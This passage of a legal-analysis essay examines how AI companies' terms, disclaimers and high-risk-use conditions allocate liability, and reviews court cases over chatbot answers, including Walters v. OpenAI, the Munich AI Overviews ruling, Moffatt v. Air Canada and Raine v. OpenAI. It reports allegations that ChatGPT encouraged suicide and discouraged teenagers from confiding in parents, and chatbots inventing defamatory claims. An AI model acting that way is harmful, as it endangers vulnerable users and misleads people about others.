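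Research on attention reminders is also mixed. In a study published in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, observed 14 people who drove with Autopilot for about a month. As the drivers learned how the reminders worked, they let fewer escalate. But a driver can satisfy a steering-wheel sensor without looking at the road, so the institute called for better safeguards to ensure that drivers were paying attention. In *Benavides*, Tesla's own evidence showed that the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash, while he was looking for his phone.

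### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

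McGee only superficially fits this description. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the fault, but this was reasonable because he had a great deal of control in the final seconds. He was pressing the accelerator, could have braked, and had about 11 seconds in which to see the junction. Even Moore agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

The idea applies better to the three months before the crash. Tesla decided where Autopilot would work, how it checked that drivers were paying attention, and how quickly a driver could clear a strikeout. Tesla also had a record of McGee's misuse. If the jury had looked only at the last few seconds, it might have overlooked these decisions and blamed McGee alone, as Tesla wanted.

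Tesla still has to pay heavily if the verdict survives, partly because the plaintiffs were bystanders. In Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a law professor points out that a driver who sued Tesla and received the same 67% share of the fault would recover nothing in most states. If McGee had hit a tree in one of those states and injured only himself, Tesla could have owed him nothing, even with the same design choices and the same 33% share of the blame. In Florida he could still have claimed 33% of his losses, because the state's 2023 bar on such claims by people mostly at fault covers only later accidents.

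## What AI companies' terms say about high-risk uses

AI companies' terms often let a business use an AI model for a decision that could badly harm someone, as long as a person checks the result. Many of these companies rely on their customers much as Tesla relied on drivers to watch the road. Sun's Java licences, by contrast, excluded dangerous uses and gave no instructions for carrying one out safely.

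### Bans, conditions and warnings

AI companies forbid some uses outright. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use" and "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has similar bans, including one on weapons software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms.

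These bans mostly concern customers who want to hurt, deceive or watch people. Meta's April 2025 policy for Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download, is closer to the old clause, which was about products that might fail. The policy bans the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Meta may have chosen a ban over a condition because it cannot monitor or switch off the copies that people run themselves.

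Companies that run models on their own computers more often attach conditions to high-risk uses. OpenAI forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, employment, critical infrastructure and product safety components. It also forbids customers from offering others tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The October 2025 version, which Practice Source quotes, did not limit this rule to people who build or offer tools for others.

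Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains" such as healthcare and housing. Google made this wording more explicit in December 2024 but said the rule was not new, according to Best of AI's *Google says customers can use its AI in 'high-risk' domains* (2024), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Amazon's responsible AI policy requires customers to assess the risks of consequential decisions and add human oversight and testing. Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers requires human oversight where an application could injure someone or affect their legal position.

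General warnings apply to every use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, state that "Output may not always be accurate" and tell users not to substitute it for professional advice. Google's general terms, which ConductAtlas (2026) dates to 5 May, contain a similar warning about medical, legal and financial advice. Such warnings alert users to possible mistakes but don't identify which tasks produce the most.

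A company's own documents can conflict. OpenAI's Terms of Use forbid individual users to make credit, employment, housing or medical decisions about a person with its output, with no exception for human review. Its usage policies, which apply to both individuals and businesses, allow such decisions if a human reviews them. A shop owner who ranks job applicants with a personal ChatGPT account therefore breaks the Terms of Use, even if they also read every application. A company doing the same through a business account may be within the rules.

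### From a disclaimer to a list of tasks

AI companies' terms still contain parts of the old clause. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, describe its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", much as Sun described Java. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to tell their own users that factual claims in the model's output may be false, just as Sun required Microsoft to pass on a notice.

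The conditions are a bigger change. In 1996, a licensee who used Sun's Java kit to control an aircraft broke its promise to Sun, however many safeguards it added. Anthropic puts steering an aircraft in a category called "High-risk Physical Actions", along with operating presses, giving someone a drug and running industrial plant. A customer may let the model do these things without a person approving each action, but only with certain controls:

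- A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails.
- The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model, must enforce limits such as speed, force, temperature or dose.

A factory that lets the model control an oven has to assign a trained operator, fit an emergency stop and install a separate cut-off that works whatever temperature the model sets. An engineer can act on these instructions, but could learn from the phrase "not fault-tolerant" only to expect a failure. The controls also address the weakness in the hospital example, where the ventilators had no independent alarm. They do not replace safety law or certification, so an aircraft maker must still satisfy aviation regulators.

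Anthropic sets requirements for using AI in advice and decisions about individuals in 11 areas, including credit, insurance and employment. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation and have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the affected person that it used AI. An insurer can skip the review if it pays a claim in full, but not if it pays only part.

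The policy does not define how much time or checking makes a review meaningful. An employer could ask one recruiter to approve thousands of rankings a day and argue that it had complied. The policy also does not give the recruiter figures on how often the model ranks applicants badly, which would help them decide what to check. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions is even less detailed, as it does not specify who should do the review or what qualifications they need.

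Anthropic's policy is also unclear about critical infrastructure. The detailed rules ban disrupting power grids and water plants, but a later reminder describes the ban more broadly, as covering "actions related to" critical infrastructure. A water company that wants the model to run its pumps cannot easily tell whether Anthropic forbids this or allows it with controls.

OpenAI used to do some of the checking itself. According to the changelog in its usage policies, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications until October 2022. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register applications and began monitoring for violations instead. In 2023 its policy still banned using its models to run energy, transport and water infrastructure. It now allows this with human review.

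In a 2025 policy update, Anthropic limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers would see and exempted dealings between businesses. It has since widened the requirements to cover anyone who uses its products for a high-risk recommendation, so a bank must meet them even if the model's output stays inside its lending department.

Conditions written for advice work less well for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots, which can make purchases and send messages. Under its service terms, users are "responsible for actions [the agents] take" and must provide oversight suited to the possible consequences, including by reviewing those actions. But many people will buy an agent because they do not want to review everything it does.

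### Who pays under the new terms

The companies also keep the older financial protections, with different versions for consumers and businesses. The table compares the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates the company's business terms to 17 June 2025. The table uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. According to ConductAtlas, a version dated January 2026 has the same exceptions to the cap.

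| Terms | Cap on the vendor's liability | Outside claims the vendor covers | Outside claims the customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Claims over use or breach, if the customer is an organisation |
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Claims over any use or breach |
| OpenAI, business | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Intellectual property | Claims over breach, the customer's application, inputs or outputs |
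| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | Intellectual property | Claims over inputs or breach of the use rules |

Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, if the liability cap is valid. Business customers get more protection, because OpenAI promises them that its services will broadly match their documentation, and both companies will defend them against claims that the model's output infringes copyright. Anthropic also requires a broader indemnity from individual users than from business customers. The individual indemnity covers claims over any use of the service, even a permitted one.

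Neither company promises to cover a business if the model contributes to an injury. For example, a factory might connect a model to a press without an independent limit on the press's force. Suppose the press crushes a visitor's hand, and the visitor wins $3 million from the model's vendor for negligence. Under Anthropic's terms, the factory would have to cover the judgment, with no cap, because the missing limit violates the usage policy. If the factory had installed every required control, the part of the indemnity for policy violations would not apply.

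The conditions therefore set out how the factory should prevent an accident and help determine who pays if one happens. The factory could still contest the indemnity. Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims that arise from Anthropic's own lawbreaking, wilful misconduct or breach of the agreement. Unlike Microsoft's, it does not expressly cover the provider's own negligence, and a court might read that omission in the factory's favour.

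The factory would be worse off under OpenAI's business terms. Their indemnity clause covers any claim related to the customer's application, so the factory could owe the $3 million even if it had followed every rule.

### Studies of the terms

Researchers have found a similar division of responsibility across many more companies. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 AI developers. The policies varied so much that a business switching models could find that its new vendor banned what the old one had allowed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, reviewed major developers' terms in *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023). It found that the terms gave deployers no assurance of quality, reliability or accuracy, although deployers need such information to make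 their own products safe.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms that European consumers must accept for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. They saved the November 2025 versions of 21 documents and answered 59 questions about each service. Two people annotated each service separately, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them settle differences. In 57 cases one annotator recorded something the other had not, and in 29 they recorded different answers. Ordinary users, who have no codebook or colleague to consult, would probably find the terms harder to interpret than the annotators did.

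None of the six companies promised accuracy or explained what its service was suitable for. All of them made users responsible for outputs as well as inputs, but none gave users guidance on controlling the outputs. Pandit and colleagues argue that users cannot fulfil this responsibility, because the company trains the model and adds hidden instructions to each request. The French company Mistral's terms for Le Chat forbid customers to report a serious incident to the authorities unless AI law requires it.

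The finding about guidance is weaker than the others. The study left out help pages and other material outside the contract, where one would expect to find practical advice. It also excluded business services, so it cannot show whether a hospital or bank gets better information. Its main point about control still holds for such customers, since they do not train the models they rent either.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) reached similar conclusions about tools that write code. Two researchers separately read 14 documents covering nine tools, then compared how each company handled ownership, responsibility and data use. The companies usually gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness. Indemnities varied more. Replit, for example, requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of its platform.

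According to Treude, these contracts treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however little the user supervised the agent. That was reasonable when a programmer accepted or rejected one line at a time, but is harder to defend when an agent rewrites a whole program. The study's sample is uneven, however, and is poor evidence about Amazon because the only document it includes for CodeWhisperer is a 2023 service level agreement, which usually covers whether a service is running.

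### Copilot "for entertainment purposes only"

A warning can also contradict how a company markets its product. Microsoft promoted Copilot, its AI assistant, for everyday work and research, but in the consumer terms that took effect in October 2025, the company described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice.

After people ridiculed the sentence in April 2026, Microsoft said it was left over from Copilot's early days as a companion to Bing search and promised to change it. The explanation is believable, since the 2023 terms for Bing's chatbot used almost the same phrase. Like Sun's stray reference to its trademark section, the phrase seems to have survived because nobody compared it with the current product. But Microsoft kept the benefit of the disclaimer throughout, and a user who read the terms would have had to guess whether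 the company meant them. The wording applied to the consumer version, while businesses that buy Copilot for Microsoft's office software have separate terms.

### Enforcement

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many use restrictions might not stand up in court. They suggested that copyright probably does not protect most model outputs or the numbers that make up a trained model, so a company may have nothing to license. Copyright law might also block some claims for breach of contract. AI companies had suspended accounts, but Henderson and Lemley found none that had sued for damages or a court order over a breach of its terms.

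This problem is most serious for downloadable models such as Llama. A company that runs its own model can enforce its rules by closing a customer's account, without going to court. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to bypass the safeguards on its AI services and produce harmful images. The case shows that a vendor will sue over some misuse, but the group's conduct was closer to a break-in than to a customer neglecting a safety condition.

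Anthropic's ban total does not show how many bans involved high-risk uses, because it covers breaches of several policies, including the rules on which countries may use its products. Automated systems can recognise a request for malware from the text alone. But careful and careless deployers may send the model identical requests, so these systems cannot detect whether a qualified person reviewed a loan decision after the model produced it, or whether an oven has a separate cut-off.

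Vendors can check whether customers provide human review. Anthropic's business terms require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about their use of the service, so the company could ask a hospital or lender for its review procedures and for records of how often staff changed the model's recommendations. No AI company appears to have published figures on such checks or announced that it cut off a customer for failing to provide human review. Some may check or cut off customers privately. If they don't, a deployer is most likely to face questions about its reviewers after an accident, when the vendor wants to rely on the indemnity.

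### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over a use restriction began before any breach, when Anthropic wanted assurances that the US Department of Defense would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. ConductAtlas attributes the designation to the company's refusal to drop the two limits. The designation restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work, and the law behind it mainly addresses sabotage by foreign adversaries.

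Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Traditional high-risk-use clauses are based on the same concern about reliability. The limit on surveillance is based on a different concern, because a model that worked perfectly would make mass surveillance easier.

The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself which lawful uses to make of Claude, but Anthropic refused to remove its two restrictions. A company that cared only about liability could have let the Pentagon take the risk, as Atheros did with Meru. Anthropic's public policy already allows it to agree different restrictions with governments if it considers the safeguards adequate. The company may also have been thinking of its reputation and staff, but it accepted a serious commercial risk to keep the restrictions.

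Government officials feared that Anthropic might interfere with military work, because it can influence how its models behave after a customer has started using them. The same power lets a vendor correct a dangerous model or cut off a careless deployer. For a military commander, a supplier that can intervene during an operation is a risk even if its reasons are good. Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else without labelling Anthropic a security threat.

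Courts have split on the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models.

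OpenAI now publishes limits on some of the same uses. Its November 2026 policy requires national security customers to preserve human judgment over the use of force and forbids mass domestic surveillance. Preserving human judgment is a looser requirement than keeping a person in charge of every strike, so the protection depends heavily on the terms of each agency's contract with OpenAI.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

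## Chatbot warnings in court

Most chatbot companies warn users that answers may be wrong, and courts have begun to decide how far such warnings protect the companies. So far, the outcomes have depended less on the warning's wording than on who sued and what they had to prove.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights organisation. Several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026). Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, realised within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and he never published it.

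Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for the company, ABA Journal reports.

Riehl had received several warnings. OpenAI warned users below the text box that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, and its terms of use required them to verify text before publishing it. The think tank AEI notes that ChatGPT had also told Riehl it could not open the link he supplied and had no information from the period when the foundation filed its complaint.

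Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary that way. Riehl had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, and was asking about a lawsuit more recent than the model's information.

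The warnings Riehl received helped OpenAI defend the case Walters brought, because a false statement damages someone's reputation only if another person believes it. A warning on flight software could not protect the vendor from a passenger's claim in the same way, since a crash injures the passenger no matter what the pilot believed.

Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent facts. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, no matter how carefully it tried to prevent them. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to reduce errors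 "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this.

The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction. Each ground was enough by itself, so OpenAI would have won even without its warnings.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman (2025) thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about when AI companies are liable. He points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing one. He also worries about judging OpenAI by industry practice, because the leading company largely sets that practice and smaller ones may struggle to match it. AEI views the ruling more positively, arguing that it encourages companies to disclose problems with their products.

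The ruling on warnings may be narrower than either view implies, because it relied on how much Riehl knew. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a local plumber, believes its false claim that the plumber was convicted of fraud, and hires someone else. The plumber could show that the claim lost them a customer and, as a private person, would not usually have to prove actual malice to recover for that loss. The company could still point to its general warning, but it would have no evidence that the homeowner doubted the answer. A Georgia trial judge's decision also does not bind other courts.

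### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court took a much stricter view a year later in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two related publishing companies or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes a January search for the name of the publishers' online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, connected it with unrelated companies and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

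The publishers complained to Google on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. A later version of the overview warned readers not to confuse the shop with one of the unrelated companies.

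Google argued that it was just displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only if it failed to act after learning of an obvious violation. German courts apply that rule to ordinary search results because a search engine cannot check every page it finds. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) dates Google's protection to the early 2000s.

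The court refused to extend the rule to the overviews. Google's AI had organised the material in its own words and added claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

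#### Why "users can check" failed

Google also argued that the links let users check an overview, and that users know they should not trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that people are generally liable for a false statement even if readers could discover the truth with more research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read the front page but not the article inside.

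The overview was complete and understandable on its own, and nothing in it indicated that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that an overview would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to open every link anyway.

Relying on users is also a problem because they have little reason to spend ten minutes checking an overview when believing a false one may lose them very little. The publisher loses a sale and possibly its reputation, but it cannot check on the user's behalf.

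The court also reasoned that if Google had to correct only obvious violations, the publishers would have no remedy for less obvious falsehoods. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. The judges thought it might be reasonable to require a complaint before Google had to investigate, but they did not need to settle that question because the publishers had complained twice.

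The ruling does not establish that Google would owe damages. Under German law, a court can order someone to stop making a false statement even if they were not at fault, whereas damages normally require fault. The publishers were also seeking an interim injunction, for which they only had to make their facts credible. They did this partly with a sworn statement that they had no connection to the other companies. The court rejected some of their requests and made them pay a fifth of the court costs.

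A more prominent warning might help Google in another case, since the court mentioned that the overview lacked one. But the comparison with headlines suggests that a brief label would not be enough, because a newspaper could hardly defend a false accusation in a headline with a note that headlines may contain mistakes.

Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* confirms that the ruling was not yet final. No higher court seems to have decided the case since. Google told The Decoder (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026) that it designs overviews to "reflect" information already on the web. That is a weak answer to this complaint, because no linked page connected the publishers to the other companies.

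### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In both of these cases, the company that built the AI also offered it to the public. Air Canada was instead a deployer from its customers' standpoint, because it had put a chatbot on its website to answer their questions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns Jake Moffatt, who used the chatbot on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died.

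Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt booked full-price flights both ways and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

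Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia, and the tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them inaccurate information, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed to the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or how Moffatt could have known which part to trust. He ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

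Many accounts of the decision overstate what it established about contractual disclaimers. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff, the document that sets out its contract with passengers, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. An airline that submitted the relevant terms might have had such a defence.

A clear warning beside the chatbot's answer might also have weakened Moffatt's claim that relying on it was reasonable. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a leading English case on careless statements, a bank avoided liability for a misleading credit reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". But a bank giving free information to another business is in a different position from an airline that invites its own customers to ask about its fares.

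Air Canada was the only respondent. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not show whether an outside company supplied it. Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the false answer may well have come from a script rather than a language model.

Moffatt did not need to find a vendor, because the airline had given the advice and could pay. Air Canada was also in the best position to prevent the mistake. It knew its own refund rules and could have checked the chatbot's answer against them. Its representative told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. If a vendor supplied the software, Air Canada's ability to recover its loss from that vendor would have depended on a contract that Moffatt never saw.

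A deployer using a modern language model has a harder task, because the model can give different answers to the same question. The airline could test its chatbot's refund answers one day, and the chatbot could still give a customer a false one the next. The airline could reduce the risk by having the chatbot display the exact text of the refund policy.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The most serious of these disputes concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in a California state court. They claimed that ChatGPT was a defective product and that the company was negligent and failed to warn users about the chatbot's dangers.

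OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed misuse of ChatGPT and cited breaches of its terms and the limit on its liability. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work.

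The 100 referrals could support either side. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to get help from people better able to provide it. The family can reply that the referrals show the system had detected the danger many times, yet the conversations continued. The driver's strikeouts in *Benavides* were likewise evidence both for and against Tesla.

The ban on self-harm has the same weakness. In California, a user's misuse of a product is a complete defense to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. By writing a rule against conversations about self-harm, OpenAI showed that it had foreseen them. Less extreme misuse can still reduce the damages.

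Raine's age may also prevent OpenAI from relying on its terms as a contract. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs or the estate's representative can cancel them. The parents' claim for their own loss is separate from any claim their son would have had, although a valid waiver by the person who died can sometimes defeat the parents' claim. Even an adult's acceptance of the terms would probably not bar a product liability claim for physical injury, for the same reasons disclaimers fail in other product cases.

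It therefore matters whether a court treats ChatGPT as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, over a teenager's death. She allowed claims about defects in the app's design but not about the ideas it expressed. That distinction will be hard to apply, because a company can change what a chatbot tends to say by training the model differently.

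California has since combined many of the private suits against OpenAI in a coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, which lets one judge handle their common questions. *Raine* raises the same questions and is probably among the combined suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones, and expect the new cases to join the proceeding. No court seems to have ruled on OpenAI's arguments about misuse and its terms in *Raine*, and the case appears not to have reached a verdict.

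### The states' suits over claims of safety

On the same day in October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long passages. Each relies on a state consumer protection law, under which a company can be liable for misleading the public. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

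The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe without good grounds, although it should have known of serious dangers. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the complaints cite the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not keep. As evidence of the dangers, the states list conversations that encouraged suicide, violence or delusions, dangerous medical advice, warnings from whistleblowers, and OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

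The suits differ in emphasis. The Arizona Attorney General's Office describes its case as one about deception over safety in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing information with their parents. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models.

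OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It told Levy that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that teenage users average less than 15 minutes a day on it. That average is of limited use because the states are most concerned about a small number of young people who may use ChatGPT far more.

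The cases are at an early stage. A federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so nine state courts may now consider similar claims separately.

#### Why a disclaimer may not cure a misleading promise

Under American consumer protection law, whether a company has misled customers generally depends on the overall impression it gives an ordinary customer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advises that a disclosure can limit or explain an advertising claim but cannot correct a false one. A company therefore cannot make a false promise prominently and withdraw it in its terms. In many states, including Arizona, courts may use the FTC's interpretations as a guide.

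OpenAI's standard warning is also about a different subject from the promises the states dispute. A parent who reads that answers "may not always be accurate" learns that ChatGPT may get a date wrong, but not that it may respond badly to a child in distress, which can be dangerous even if every factual statement in the conversation is true.

General warnings can also omit specific dangers that a company knows about. DuPont's warning to Vitek, by contrast, cited specific failures. If OpenAI knew that certain kinds of long conversations were dangerous, a line about occasional mistakes would have been a poor substitute for a warning about those conversations.

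The states also benefit from never having accepted OpenAI's terms. The cap on what a user can recover does not apply to a penalty owed to Arkansas, and a state enforcing its own law can often win without proving that a particular person was injured. Florida's complaint focuses on advertising from the start, opening with a page from OpenAI's website about parental controls and the reply "Not so" (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Among other remedies, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

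OpenAI still has a reasonable defence. A statement that a product has safeguards is not a guarantee that they will always work, and courts often treat vague praise such as "safe" or "trustworthy" as opinion. OpenAI also publishes reports on the risks of its models. The states will have to identify particular statements that misled people, not just prove that ChatGPT sometimes caused harm.

### The claimant, the harm and the speaker

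The table compares the disputes on the points that seem to matter most.

| Dispute | Claimant | Alleged harm | Whose statement or product | Effect of the warning or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | Person named in the answer | Reputation | OpenAI's, for the sake of the negligence claim | Helped defeat the claim |
| Munich | Companies named in the answer | Reputation and trade | Google's own statement | Users' ability to check was no defence |
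| *Moffatt* | User | Money | The airline's own statement | Airline did not prove its terms |
| *Raine* | User's parents | Death | Undecided | Undecided |
| State suits | State governments | Deception of consumers | OpenAI's own marketing | Undecided |

The Georgia judge considered a single reader who had good reason to doubt what he read. The Munich judges considered ordinary search users and thought most of them would have no reason to look further. The remedies were also different. Walters wanted damages, for which he had to prove fault, while the publishers needed only an order to stop. Who used the AI does not explain the opposite results, because neither Walters nor the publishers had asked the question that led to the false answer.

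Warnings about accuracy help a company most when the harm depends on someone believing the chatbot's answer. The alleged damage to Walters's reputation depended on that, and Moffatt's financial loss partly did, since Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. Such a warning is much less relevant to the *Raine* family's claim, which concerns the effect of months of conversation on a vulnerable teenager.

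A company also has a harder time blaming users once a court treats the AI's words as the company's own. Google could not shift responsibility to the websites it linked to, and Air Canada could not shift it to its chatbot. The attorneys general largely avoid the question of whether ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own words, because OpenAI's staff wrote the safety claims.

*Moffatt* is the most relevant of these decisions for a business that puts another company's model on its website. The customer can sue the business for a false answer without knowing who made the model. The business can then seek compensation from the vendor, but under terms like OpenAI's it could usually recover no more than a year's fees, however many customers received the same false answer.

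## Medical advice from chatbots that disclaim medical use

OpenAI's service terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, but in 2026 the company launched three products for health questions. Under US law, regulators can consider what OpenAI built and how it advertised these products, so the exclusion alone does not determine whether the products are medical devices.

### Three health products

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public, on 7 January. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Users can connect their medical records, upload photos and ask the chatbot to explain test results. OpenAI's marketing also showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms, according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people already ask ChatGPT about health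 and wellness every week.

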